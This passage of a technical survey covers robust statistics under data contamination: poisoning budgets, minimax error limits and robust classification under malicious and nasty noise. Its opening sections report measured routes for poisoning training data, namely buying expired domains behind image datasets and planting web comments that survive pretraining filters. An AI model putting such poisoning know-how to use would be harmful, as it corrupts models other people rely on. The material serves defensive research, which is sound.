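| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images buyable for $1,000 |
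|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,400 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 610 |

These figures describe what an attacker could have done. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of such an attack in CC-3M and LAION-400M and found none. The number of contaminated examples matters as well as their share of the dataset, because some attacks need only a few examples however large the dataset is. The attacker here can change images but not captions, and can read the captions before deciding which domains to buy, so strong contamination is the safer model.

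After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets added cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader reject any image that has changed. This removes the threat from expired domains, but it can also discard much of the dataset. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Rejecting the other 1.8 million is itself a large deletion, and it moves the training distribution away from the clean one if those images differ systematically from the ones that remain.

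More recently, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues measured how much of a language model's training data an attacker could reach by posting comments on other people's websites (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026). They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated the attack by replacing real comments with planted text. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained them passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%.

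That figure is a share of the pages crawled, but a budget needs the share of pages that remain after filtering. That share is larger, because filters discard clean pages too. If pages with comments passed the filters at the same rate as all others, the share would be 3.4% × 71.9%, or about 2.4%. The share also depends on the unit counted, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words and an altered document may be almost entirely clean text.

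Both percentages assume that the attacker posts on every page with comments. Some sites would block automated posts, but Graf and colleagues did not test this on live websites. Other developers also use different filters. However, a full budget has to include every way an attacker can add text to the training data, not just comments. Advertisements are not one of these ways, because the version of the page that Common Crawl stores does not include their text.

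### The cost of a wrong budget

Provenance gives a rough estimate of ε, so it matters how much harm an error can do. Vallinayagam and colleagues studied this for tests that decide between two known distributions, p and q. If ε is known only to lie in some range, the best worst-case choice is to calibrate the test to the top of the range. They prove that a slight overestimate can then raise the required sample size by a polynomial factor, for example from order 1/ε^1.5 to order 1/ε². A slight underestimate can make the test fail completely.

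Overestimating the contamination budget can increase the amount of data needed, as the three-outcome example from the previous section shows. A TV adversary with a budget of exactly 1% could make the third outcome uninformative. With a budget of 0.9%, the adversary can only move its probabilities under p and q from 0.02 and 0 to 0.011 and 0.009, so the outcome still provides some evidence. An analyst who assumes 1% when the truth is 0.9% gives up that evidence and has to collect more data to compensate.

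Suppose the analyst assumes 0.9% contamination when the true level is 1%. The calibrated test treats each appearance of the third outcome as slight evidence for p. When the data come from q, the adversary can make that outcome appear in 1% of rows instead of the expected 0.9%. If this false evidence outweighs the evidence from the other two outcomes, the probability that the test wrongly returns p approaches 1 as the sample grows.

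How much this matters depends on the size of the budget. Vallinayagam and colleagues define a version of the example for every small ε, with p and q always 10ε apart. Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following (the sample sizes are accurate up to a constant factor):

| ε | Sample needed at ε, relative to 0.9ε | Underestimate at which this attack defeats the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 times | 93% |
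| 0.001% | 17 times | 12% |
| 0.0001% | 158 times | 6% |

In this example, a relative error of 10% in the budget hardly matters when the budget is 1%, but it can be serious at the tiny budgets typical of web-scale datasets.

Vallinayagam and colleagues show that when ε is at most a quarter of the distance between p and q, the required sample size is at least on the order of 1/TV(p, q) and at most on the order of 1/TV(p, q)². Raising ε by a small multiple of ε² changes the sample size by at most a constant factor, though at ε = 1% that is an increase of only about 0.001 percentage points.

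Estimating a Gaussian mean is less sensitive to the budget. In *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) prove that in one dimension the best achievable error is of the order of the larger of 1/√n and ε. A budget that is 10% too high therefore makes the stated error at most about 10% too high. With fewer than about √n bad rows, or 224 out of 50,000, contamination adds error of at most the same order as ordinary sampling error, so the exact budget hardly matters.

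### Methods that need no budget

The median and the Scheffé test can both be computed without knowing ε. Chen and colleagues recommend the Scheffé test, which checks how often a single well-chosen event occurs, for deciding between two distributions. Their guarantee for Huber contamination requires only that p and q be more than 2ε apart, though this cannot be checked without some idea of ε. In the three-outcome example, p and q are 10ε apart, so the test works without any calibration. At ε = 1%, about 1,150 examples are enough to keep the sum of the two error probabilities below 0.1.

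The same difficulty arises with the median, which gives a good estimate but no indication of how far off it may be. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give a 95% confidence interval for a Gaussian mean under Huber contamination that extends on either side of the median by

√(2.1π) · (1.36/√n + ε).

With 50,000 measurements, this is ±0.016 if ε is 0 and ±0.041 if ε is 1%. The analyst has to supply ε to calculate it.

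Luo and Gao then consider intervals that must remain valid for every ε up to 5% but become shorter when the data are cleaner. The best possible length is of order 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)), compared with 1/√n + ε when ε is known. Even with no contamination, allowing for the possibility of it keeps the length at order 1/√(log n), so halving the interval requires raising the sample size to its fourth power.

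They also construct an interval that achieves this order, using quantiles far out in the tails, where a Gaussian has few observations. For 50,000 clean measurements, their formula gives about ±0.54, while the median interval with an assumed maximum contamination of 5% gives ±0.14. The adaptive interval is shorter in the limit of very large samples, but it would still be about ±0.28 with a trillion clean measurements. For any realistic dataset, an analyst who can defend a ceiling of 5% does better to use the median interval with that ceiling than a method that adapts to an unknown ε.

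## Computing the error that no method can avoid

The contamination model and its budget set a minimum error that no estimator can beat. Anyone judging a dataset can compute this minimum before choosing a method. If it is larger than the task allows, a better estimator or more data from the same source will not reduce the error enough.

### Two explanations for the same data

The calculation uses the two-point argument associated with Lucien Le Cam. Suppose two possible clean distributions, P₁ and P₂, have parameters θ₁ and θ₂ that are a distance Δ apart, and the adversary can turn either distribution into the same contaminated distribution P'.

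The file then has the same distribution whichever clean distribution is the true one, and so does the estimator's answer. Any answer's distances to θ₁ and θ₂ add up to at least Δ, so it misses at least one of them by Δ/2 or more. The probabilities of missing θ₁ and of missing θ₂ by that much therefore add up to at least 1. For at least one of the two clean distributions, the estimator is wrong by Δ/2 or more at least half of the time.

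This argument does not depend on the sample size, so the unavoidable error is the same with a billion rows as with a thousand. Zhu and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to estimators that use random numbers.

Suppose that 1% of the photographs in a very large training set carry the label "lynx", and the task is to estimate their share under the clean distribution. A TV adversary with a budget of 1% may have added all of these photographs or removed an equal number, so the clean share could be anything from 0% to 2%. An estimate of 1% is off by at most one percentage point, while any other estimate could be off by more.

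A Huber adversary can only dilute the genuine lynxes, so the clean share lies between 0 and 0.01/0.99, or 1.01%. A subtractive adversary can't have added any lynxes, so the clean share lies between 0.99% and 1.99%. In both cases the unavoidable error is about half a percentage point.

### How close the clean distributions must be

The adversary can merge P₁ and P₂ only if the total variation distance between them is small enough, and how small depends on the contamination model. P₁ and P₂ have densities p₁ and p₂.

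Under Huber contamination, the adversary only adds, so the contaminated density is at least (1 − ε)p₁ everywhere. If P₂ can also explain the data, it is at least (1 − ε)p₂ as well, and therefore at least (1 − ε) times the larger of the two. The larger density encloses an area of 1 + TV(P₁, P₂), made up of the area under p₁ and the excess of p₂ over p₁. Since the contaminated density has area 1, it can exist only if

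(1 − ε)(1 + TV(P₁, P₂)) ≤ 1, which means TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

When this holds, the adversary uses planted data to fill the gap between (1 − ε)p₁ and the common density, and does the same for (1 − ε)p₂. Chen and colleagues use this threshold in their general theory. At a budget of 1%, the threshold is 0.0101.

Under TV contamination, P' must lie within ε of both P₁ and P₂, so by the triangle inequality P₁ and P₂ are at most 2ε apart. Such a P' exists for any pair that close, because the even mixture ½P₁ + ½P₂ lies halfway between them. The University of Washington notes use a simpler version of the argument, in which P₂ is the contaminated form of P₁ and the two are only ε apart. Using the midpoint doubles the permitted distance, and for a Gaussian mean it roughly doubles the error proven to be unavoidable.

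Subtractive contamination bounds the contaminated density from above, whereas Huber contamination bounds it from below. No outcome's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ε), so a contaminated density that could come from either P₁ or P₂ must lie under both p₁ and p₂ when multiplied by 1 − ε. The area under both curves is 1 − TV(P₁, P₂), which must therefore be at least 1 − ε, so TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε. When this holds, Zhu and colleagues prove that rescaling the overlap to area 1 produces a distribution that the adversary can reach from either P₁ or P₂ by deletion.

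A strong adversary can imitate a TV adversary that has a slightly smaller budget. The limits below for a TV budget of 1% therefore also apply, almost unchanged, to an insider who may replace 1.2% of 50,000 rows.

### The mean of a Gaussian

Two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means Δ apart have total variation distance 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x. Setting this distance equal to each threshold t and solving for Δ/2 gives the unavoidable error, Φ⁻¹((1 + t)/2), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

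| Budget ε | Huber: Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))) | TV: Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε) | Subtractive: Φ⁻¹((1+ε)/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0127 | 0.0251 | 0.0125 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.253 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.431 | 0.674 | 0.319 |
| 40% | 0.967 | 1.282 | 0.524 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 2.33 | 0.659 |

The entries are in standard deviations. If the measurements are temperatures with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, a TV budget of 1% makes an error of 0.13 degrees unavoidable.

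With unlimited data, the median's worst-case error equals these figures exactly. The equations below assume a clean mean of 0. A Huber adversary moves the median furthest by placing all the added data above it, so the median t solves (1 − ε)Φ(t) = 1/2. A TV adversary moves probability ε from below the median to above it, which gives Φ(t) − ε = 1/2. A subtractive adversary deletes the top ε of the distribution, so the median drops to where Φ(t) = (1 − ε)/2. Solving each equation gives the corresponding column of the table, except that t is negative in the subtractive case. No estimator can have a smaller worst-case error with unlimited data. Even against deletion, the ordinary mean does worse, moving more than twice as far as the median at a budget of 1%.

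The contamination that makes two Gaussians indistinguishable consists mostly of ordinary-looking values, not obvious outliers. At a Huber budget of 1%, the two clean means each lie 0.0127 from their midpoint. To disguise the lower Gaussian, the adversary adds values above the midpoint with density proportional to p₂ − p₁, which is very nearly x·e^(−x²/2). Most of these values lie between half a standard deviation and two standard deviations above the midpoint. Of 500 planted rows among 50,000, only about 6 lie more than three standard deviations above the midpoint, compared with about 67 genuine rows, so discarding extreme values would remove far more good data than bad.

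The contaminated distribution as a whole is also hard to distinguish from a Gaussian. Its cumulative probabilities differ from those of a true Gaussian by at most about 0.15 percentage points, while those of 50,000 clean draws can easily be off by 0.6 points by chance. Under TV contamination, the contaminated distribution can be exactly Gaussian, so a histogram that looks normal is no evidence that the mean is right.

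This limit holds only if the adversary can choose the shape of the planted data. It does not apply to mean-shift contamination, where noise spreads the bad values to both sides of any centre the adversary chooses.

### How much data is worth collecting

Sampling error shrinks as the file grows, but the error from contamination does not. If the planted values lie away from the centre, the median of n rows under Huber contamination has a standard deviation of about 1.25/((1 − ε)√n) and a bias of about 1.25ε/(1 − ε). The standard deviation and the bias are equal when n = 1/ε², which is 10,000 rows for ε = 1%.

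| Rows | Sampling error of the median | Bias from 1% Huber contamination | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0400 | 0.0127 | 0.0420 |
| 10,000 | 0.0127 | 0.0127 | 0.0179 |
| 50,000 | 0.0057 | 0.0127 | 0.0139 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0127 | 0.0127 |

Increasing the file from 50,000 rows to a million lowers the error by about 8%. Under TV contamination the bias is twice as large, so adding rows beyond about 1/(4ε²), or 2,500, reduces the error only slightly.

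A small dataset known to be clean can give a more accurate estimate than a large one that may be contaminated. The mean of m clean measurements has a standard error of 1/√m, which equals 0.0127, the unavoidable error against the worst Huber adversary with a 1% budget, when m is about 6,200. Against that adversary, even unlimited data therefore gives an estimate no more accurate than the mean of about 6,200 clean measurements. Against a TV adversary, the figure is about 1,600.

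### When only the variance is known

These limits assume that the clean data are exactly Gaussian, with only the mean unknown. If less is known about the clean distribution, more pairs of candidates are possible and the minimum error rises.

Suppose we know only that the variance is at most 1. The University of Washington notes compare a distribution that always gives 0 with one that gives 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. At a budget of 1%, the second distribution gives 10 once in a hundred draws on average. Its mean is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and its variance is 0.01 × 100 − 0.1² = 0.99, which is within the limit.

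A file with 1% tens and 99% zeros has two possible explanations. The tens may be rare but real events, like large claims in an insurance portfolio, in which case the true mean is 0.1. Or the clean value may always be 0 and a Huber adversary may have inserted every ten, in which case the true mean is 0. The two means differ by √ε = 0.1, so any estimate computed from the file is off by at least √ε/2 = 0.05 in one of the two cases.

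A symmetric version of the example doubles the unavoidable error. The file now contains 98% zeros, 1% tens and 1% minus tens. A Huber adversary with a 1% budget may have added all the tens or all the minus tens. The clean mean is −0.101 in the first case and 0.101 in the second, and both clean distributions still have a variance just below 1. The unavoidable error is therefore 0.101, eight times the error for a Gaussian with the same budget.

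Zhu and colleagues give the order of the smallest worst-case error under several assumptions about the tails. The table adds the Gaussian case and leaves out constant factors.

| What is known about the clean distribution | Order of the unavoidable error | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with known standard deviation | ε | 0.01 |
| Tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | ε√ln(1/ε) | 0.021 |
| Bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
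| Bounded variance | √ε | 0.1 |

The rows differ by larger factors as the budget shrinks. At 0.01%, the first and last rows differ by a factor of 100. Using the Gaussian figure for heavy-tailed data, such as incomes or file sizes, may therefore badly understate the error.

### The modulus of continuity

Each of these calculations looks for the pair of clean distributions that lie within a certain total variation distance but differ most in the quantity of interest. The largest such difference is the modulus of continuity:

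ω(τ) = the largest gap between θ₁ and θ₂ over all allowed pairs with TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ τ.

Chen and colleagues credit the idea to the statisticians David Donoho and Richard Liu. The minimum error is half of ω(τ), with τ set to the threshold for the contamination model. For a Gaussian mean, ω(τ) = 2Φ⁻¹((1 + τ)/2), and half of this gives the columns of the earlier table.

When the target is a single number, the budget is known and data are unlimited, the smallest possible worst-case error is exactly half the modulus. The clean distributions that the adversary could have turned into P' have a range of parameter values, and an estimator that returns the midpoint of this range has an error of at most half its width. Any two of these distributions can be turned into the same P', so the width cannot exceed the modulus.

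For other targets whose error is a distance, such as the length of an error vector, Zhu and colleagues show that half the modulus, ω(2ε)/2, is within a factor of 2 of the unavoidable error under TV contamination. A method can pick any allowed clean distribution within ε of P' and report its parameter. The true clean distribution is also within ε of P', so the two distributions are at most 2ε apart and the error is at most ω(2ε).

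A limited sample adds its own error. Xu, Bello and Honorio state Le Cam's bound for this case in *A Le Cam Type Bound for Adversarial Learning and Applications* (2020). The average error is at least Δ/4 times the overlap between the two distributions of the whole sample, where the overlap is the area under both densities. For two clean Gaussians with means 1/√n apart, the distributions of an n-row sample have an overlap of 0.617 for every n, so the average error is at least about 0.15/√n.

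Xu and colleagues extend the bound by letting the adversary choose the contaminated distributions that overlap most. The result depends heavily on which two clean distributions are used. Their Gaussian-mean example again places the means 1/√n apart, so with 50,000 rows the bound can't exceed 0.0026. But a TV adversary with a budget of 1% makes an error of 0.025 unavoidable. To get that figure from the bound, the two means have to be as far apart as the adversary can hide, a distance that does not shrink with n.

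Chen and colleagues combine the two sources of error in a general theorem. If no method can beat an error M(0) on clean data, then under Huber contamination the worst-case error is, with at least some fixed probability, of the order of

max(M(0), ω(ε/(1 − ε)))

or larger. The adversary may choose to do nothing, so the limit for clean data still applies, and the two-point argument supplies the other term.

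For a Gaussian mean with d coordinates and squared error, the clean rate is d/n and the modulus is of order ε². The contamination term does not depend on d because the total variation distance between two such Gaussians depends only on the straight-line distance between their means. Contamination adds more error than sampling does once the number of bad rows exceeds roughly √(nd). With 50,000 rows, this threshold is about 2,200 bad rows for 100 coordinates and 224 for one. Sampling error can therefore mask more contamination in high dimensions, although an estimator that reaches the limit is harder to find.

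The exponent of ε in the unavoidable error depends on what is being estimated. *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* (Liu and Gao, 2018) studies estimates of a density's height at one point, for instance how common values near zero are. If the density's slope is bounded, a bump of height h must have a width of at least order h, and therefore an area of at least order h². The adversary can hide a bump with an area of about ε, so its height can reach about √ε. At a budget of 1%, the unavoidable error is of order 0.1 instead of 0.01. Smoother densities require wider bumps for the same height, and for smoothness β (β = 1 is the bounded slope) the error is of order ε^(β/(β+1)).

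Chen and colleagues find a different exponent when the error is measured at the worst point along a noisy curve. The modulus is then of order ε^(2β/(2β+1)), or about 0.046 at a budget of 1% with β = 1. In sparse principal component analysis, which looks for the few variables behind the main direction of variation, the modulus for squared error is (ε/λ)², where λ is the strength of the signal. When the signal is weak, two very different directions produce almost the same data, so a small budget is enough to make them indistinguishable.

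### When the modulus gives the wrong answer

Half the modulus is a valid lower limit on the error only if the errors of any single answer under the two explanations must add up to at least the gap between them. This condition holds when the error is a distance between parameters. It can fail for classifiers, because a compromise classifier may have low error under both explanations.

Zhu and colleagues construct such a case. A classifier labels inputs as positive if they exceed some cutoff. The correct cutoff is 1 under P₁ and 3 under P₂, so the two disagree about every input in between. With a TV budget of 1%, one version of the example has the following shares of inputs there:

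| Input | Share under P₁ | Share under P₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 2.5 | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The distributions lie 2% apart, so the adversary can make them indistinguishable. The modulus is also 2%, because the perfect classifier for P₂ errs on 2% of inputs under P₁. A cutoff of 2 errs on only 0.2% of inputs under either distribution, but half the modulus suggests that an error of 1% is unavoidable. Other versions of the example make this discrepancy arbitrarily large. The remedy is to replace half the modulus with half the smallest total error that any single answer can have under the two distributions. Here that gives the correct value, 0.2%.

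Restrictions on the contamination can also change the limit. Liu and Gao consider planted data whose density is itself smooth and bounded. Their proof writes out two explanations that give identical data:

- clean density f₀, contamination density a + b
- clean density f₀ + εb/(1 − ε), contamination density a

Here b is a small bump with total area 0, positive in the middle and negative at the sides. Both explanations give the same mixture, (1 − ε)f₀ + εa + εb, but the bump is part of the contamination in one and part of the clean density in the other. The two clean densities differ by order ε at the centre of the bump, so with this restriction the unavoidable error is of order ε instead of the larger ε^(β/(β+1)).

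If the contamination also has zero density at the point of interest, the error vanishes with unlimited data. With a limited sample, contamination still adds error, because an estimator has to average over a neighbourhood of the point and planted values nearby distort the average. Liu and Gao show that the squared error then includes a term of order n^(−2β₁/(2β₁+1)) · ε^(2/(2β₁+1)), where β₁ is the smoothness of the contamination. This term matters when the contamination is rougher than the clean density. It depends on both the sample size and the budget, so it appears in neither the clean rate nor the limit for unlimited data.

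### From two candidates to many

Comparing two candidates is enough to find the contamination term, but it underestimates the sampling error in high dimensions. Two Gaussian means a fixed distance apart are equally hard to distinguish in one dimension and in a thousand, so a two-point argument gives a squared error of 1/n when the correct value in d dimensions is d/n.

Fano's method uses M possible means within a ball of radius r, with every two of them at least some fixed fraction of r apart. In d dimensions, M can grow exponentially in d. An estimator whose error is well below that separation would identify the right candidate, which requires about ln M units of information. Each row provides at most about r² units, because Gaussians whose means are of order r apart are nearly the same. With n rows, identification therefore fails unless nr² is at least of order ln M, which is of order d.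 The unavoidable squared error is thus at least of order d/n.

Prior knowledge about the mean reduces the number of candidates. If at most s of the d coordinates are nonzero, ln M falls to about s·ln(ed/s), where e ≈ 2.718, which can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Sparsity does not reduce the contamination term, which is the error due to planted rows, because two sparse vectors a distance ε apart are enough for the two-point argument.

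### Why estimation ends at one half

Total variation distance never exceeds 1. The TV threshold 2ε and the Huber threshold ε/(1 − ε) both reach 1 at ε = 1/2, so at that budget the adversary can make any two clean distributions indistinguishable. If half the data come from a Gaussian centred at 0 and half from one centred at a million, either half could be the clean data. The modulus is infinite unless outside knowledge bounds the mean. Robust statisticians call this limiting budget the breakdown point.

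The threshold for deletion, by contrast, is ε itself, which reaches 1 only when the adversary may delete all the data. An adversary who deletes half of a Gaussian can shift the median by at most 0.674 standard deviations.

Most earlier theory assumes that the budget stays a fixed distance below one half. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, remove that assumption for strong contamination of up to k rows out of n, with ε = k/n. With standard deviation 1 and no constraint on the mean, the smallest worst-case squared error is of the order of

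max(d/(n(1 − 2ε)), ε² ln(e/(1 − 2ε))).

The first term is the clean rate with n − 2k rows in place of n. If there are two candidate means, for example, the adversary can replace k genuine rows with k draws from the wrong candidate. Whichever candidate is true, the file then holds k rows from each that cancel out, and only the remaining n − 2k rows help identify the true mean. With 50,000 rows and a budget of 49%, that leaves 1,000 rows. Peng and Neykov extend this argument to many candidates and then apply Fano's method.

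The second term comes from two candidates that the adversary can make indistinguishable. They need to overlap by only 1 − 2ε, which is small when ε is near one half. The overlap of two Gaussians shrinks roughly like e^(−Δ²/8) as the gap Δ between them widens, so Δ² grows very slowly, like the logarithm of 1/(1 − 2ε). In one dimension with unlimited data, raising the TV budget from 49% to 49.99% raises the unavoidable error from 2.33 to only 3.72 standard deviations, although the error is infinite at 50%.

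The number of coordinates determines which term is larger. With 50,000 rows, 10,000 coordinates and a budget of 49%, the sampling term is 10 (up from 0.2 for clean data) and the contamination term is about 1.2. If at most ten coordinates are nonzero, the sampling term falls to about 0.08, while the contamination term stays at about 1.2.

When more than half the data is contaminated, a method can no longer give a single reliable answer, but it may be able to give a short list of candidates. Peng and Neykov point to list-decodable learning, which guarantees that one candidate on the list is close to the truth. For the file split between 0 and a million, the list would contain both values, and choosing between them would require information from outside the file.

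## The unavoidable error of a classifier

The two-point argument also works for classifiers, with two possible labelling rules instead of two possible means. Suppose the task is to tell cats from lynxes, and a true function gives every photograph its correct label. A classifier's error is the probability that it disagrees with the true function on a fresh photograph from the clean distribution. With 50,000 training photographs and a budget ε of 2%, the adversary controls about 1,000 rows.

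### One photograph with contradictory labels

Suppose one photograph makes up 4% of the clean data, or about 2,000 rows. Two candidate functions differ only on this photograph, which one labels "cat" and the other labels "lynx". Whichever function is true, the adversary changes the label on a random half of the copies. Either way, the file then holds 1,000 copies labelled "cat" and 1,000 labelled "lynx". A classifier that always gives this photograph the same label is wrong on 4% of fresh examples under one of the two functions.

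In general, the photograph has probability 2ε and a fixed answer has error 2ε. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, credits the construction to Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz, who introduced nasty noise in 2002. The adversary in this construction changes only labels, so the same limit holds when it cannot change the photographs.

Under malicious noise, chance decides which rows the adversary may replace, so it cannot single out the genuine copies. It can only add contradictory ones. If the photograph has probability w in the clean data, its genuine copies make up (1 − ε)w of the file, and the adversary can match them when (1 − ε)w = ε. A fixed answer then errs by

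w = ε/(1 − ε).

At 2% contamination, the adversary plants 1,000 wrongly labelled copies to balance 1,000 genuine ones. There are 49,000 genuine rows, so the error is 1,000/49,000, or 2.04%. Michael Kearns and Ming Li established this limit in 1993. It equals the Huber threshold from the previous section, because the total variation distance between the two labelled distributions is the probability that the two functions disagree on a random photograph.

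### Why empirical risk minimisation reaches these limits

Empirical risk minimisation picks, from a chosen class of functions, one that disagrees with as few labels in the file as possible. If the true function belongs to the class, it disagrees with at most the 1,000 planted rows, so the chosen function also disagrees with at most 1,000 rows, all of which may be genuine. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, point out that the chosen function may also misclassify every genuine row that the adversary removed, since the learner never sees them. Planted rows can therefore add an error of up to ε and deleted rows up to another ε, for a total of up to 2,000 of the original 50,000 rows, or 4%.

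Under malicious noise, the 49,000 remaining rows are a fair sample of the clean data, so the deleted rows cause no extra error. The chosen function misclassifies at most 1,000 of the 49,000, which is again 2.04%.

These counts describe the file, and they carry over to fresh photographs only if the class is simple enough. The VC dimension d again measures this, with functions in the class taking the place of events. A sample of order d/γ² rows keeps the additional error below γ. (Learning theorists usually write η for the budget and ε for this additional error.)

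### Predictions that use a coin

The limit of 2ε holds only if the classifier always gives the same answer to a given photograph. A randomised classifier that labels the contested photograph "lynx" half of the time errs on only 2% of examples, whichever function is true. This equals half the modulus of continuity, which no fixed classifier can guarantee here, because none lies halfway between two functions that differ on a single photograph. Randomising in this way amounts to reporting a probability.

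In 1999, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that randomised predictions could reduce the error under malicious noise to 6/7 of Kearns and Li's limit, or 1.75% at a 2% budget. They also proved that no method could get below half of it. They could approach one half only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. In April 2026, Blanc reached it with a sample of order d/γ², and found the optimal error under the other models:

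| Contamination model | Fixed answers | At 2% | Randomised predictions | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | ε/(1 − ε) | 2.04% | ½ · ε/(1 − ε) | 1.02% |
| Nasty noise, distribution of inputs unknown | 2ε | 4% | 3ε/2 | 3% |
| Nasty noise, distribution of inputs known | 2ε | 4% | ε | 2% |
| Changed labels only | 2ε | 4% | ε | 2% |

For malicious noise, Blanc looks for a classifier that satisfies a condition for every candidate function in the class: on the rows the candidate labels correctly, the classifier's expected number of mistakes is at most half the number of rows the candidate gets wrong. The true function labels all 49,000 genuine rows correctly and gets at most the 1,000 planted rows wrong, so the classifier's expected number of mistakes on the genuine rows is at most 500, or 1.02%.

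The algorithm builds this classifier from a weighted collection of candidates. In each round, it finds the candidate whose condition the current classifier violates most and moves weight towards it. Finding that candidate takes one run of empirical risk minimisation on reweighted rows, and on the order of 1/γ rounds are enough. To label a photograph, the final classifier draws seven functions at random from the collection. It returns their majority vote with probability 16/19, and otherwise the first function's answer. If functions with 60% of the weight answer "lynx", the classifier answers "lynx" about 69% of the time.

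Majority votes are necessary because they can give a combination of answers that no single function in the class gives. Suppose the class contains 50 functions, each of which labels exactly one of 50 photographs "lynx", and every label in the file is "cat". A majority vote can answer "cat" for all 50 photographs. A random choice among functions in the class must sometimes answer "lynx", and Blanc shows that its error under malicious noise can be as high as 2%.

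Someone who needs fixed answers can often keep most of the improvement by flipping the coin once for each photograph and giving the same answer from then on. Blanc proves that if no photograph has a probability above p, this adds an error of order at most √(p ln(1/δ)), except with probability δ. For p of one in a million and δ of 1%, that is about 0.2 percentage points, up to a constant factor. The gap between fixed and randomised answers therefore matters mostly for data in which a few inputs recur often, such as survey records with a handful of yes-or-no questions. For such inputs, having a person check the disputed labels may be easier.

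### Deletions that leave no trace

Under nasty noise, the same seven-function classifier makes at most 500 mistakes in expectation on the surviving genuine rows. In the worst case, it also gets all 1,000 deleted rows wrong, for a total of 1,500 out of 50,000, or 3%.

Blanc proves that no method can do better in general without knowing how often each input should appear. The proof uses a TV adversary, which is weaker than a nasty one. With about 1,000 ordinary photographs and a budget of 2%, the construction looks like this:

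| Photograph | Share of clean data | Share of file | Labels in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9% | 3.8% | Half right, half wrong |
| B | 2% | 0.1% | All wrong |
| Each ordinary photograph | 0.1% | 0.1% | All right |

The adversary has replaced the genuine copies of B with mislabelled copies of A and a few mislabelled copies of B. The learner can detect that the labels of A are useless, but it cannot distinguish B from the ordinary photographs. Rejecting all the labels on B and the ordinary photographs would cause far more errors than accepting them, so the best classifier gets B wrong every time and A wrong half of the time. Its error is about 2% + 1% = 3%.

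A learner given the clean distribution would detect that B should make up 2% of the file. It could then flip a coin for B as well as for A, which would reduce the error to about 2%.

In late 2025, Blanc and colleagues had already found the general relation behind the 3%. If a method has error τ under malicious noise for every distribution of inputs, it can be converted into one with error of about

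τ(1 − ε) + ε

under nasty noise. Their proof starts with TV contamination, which keeps a share 1 − ε of the clean data. Since deletion only changes the distribution of inputs, the method's error on this part is at most τ. On the deleted part, the error is at most 1. The subsampling theorem of Blanc and Valiant then extends the result to nasty noise.

At 2% contamination, the best fixed answers under malicious noise have τ = 2.04%, which the formula converts to 4%. Randomised predictions have τ = 1.02%, which it converts to 3%. Blanc's example with photographs A and B shows that no general conversion can have a smaller overhead.

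Without knowledge of the input distribution, learning also breaks down at a smaller contamination budget than estimating a Gaussian mean does. The error limit 3ε/2 reaches 50% when the budget ε is one third, and at that point labelling each photograph by coin flip does just as well without any data.

### Charging each candidate for the corruption it implies

To reach an error of ε when the distribution of inputs is known, Blanc scores each candidate function by the share of the dataset that the adversary must have corrupted if that candidate is the true function. This score is the total variation distance between the dataset and a clean dataset labelled by the candidate.

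The candidates contradict one another, so no classifier can be close to all of them. But a classifier may be able to keep its error against each candidate below that candidate's charge. The true function's charge is at most ε, so such a classifier's error is at most ε, even though the learner does not know which candidate is true.

The learner cannot compute this distance exactly, but any single event gives a lower bound on it. Blanc uses the event "the candidate gets the label wrong, or a detector flags the photograph", where a detector is a rule that picks out suspicious inputs. If the candidate is the true function, it gets no clean label wrong, so the event's clean probability is simply the share of clean photographs that the detector flags. The charge is therefore at least

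(share of rows mislabelled or flagged) − (share of clean photographs flagged).

The learner takes the largest value over a limited set of detectors. Limiting the set keeps sampling error small.

Counting wrong labels alone is not enough. Suppose the adversary deletes every copy of a photograph that makes up 2% of the clean data and replaces them with correctly labelled copies of another photograph. Every label in the file is then correct, so two candidates that disagree only about the missing photograph both have a count of zero, but no classifier can agree perfectly with both. A detector that flags the overrepresented photograph raises both charges to 2%. Guessing the missing photograph's label by coin flip gives an error of only 1% against either candidate.

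To show that a suitable classifier always exists, Blanc first considers an arbitrary weighting of the candidates and classifies by weighted majority vote. Let a be the majority's lead on a given photograph, so that the majority has a share (1 + a)/2 of the weight. Each candidate in the majority has a detector that flags the photograph with probability a/(1 + a), while the detectors of the minority do not flag it. On average over the candidates:

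- For a clean photograph, the vote's error is (1 − a)/2 and the probability of a flag is a/2. These add up to exactly 1/2.
- For a row in the file, the probability of a wrong label or a flag is 1/2 if the row's label matches the majority, and (1 + a)/2 if it does not.

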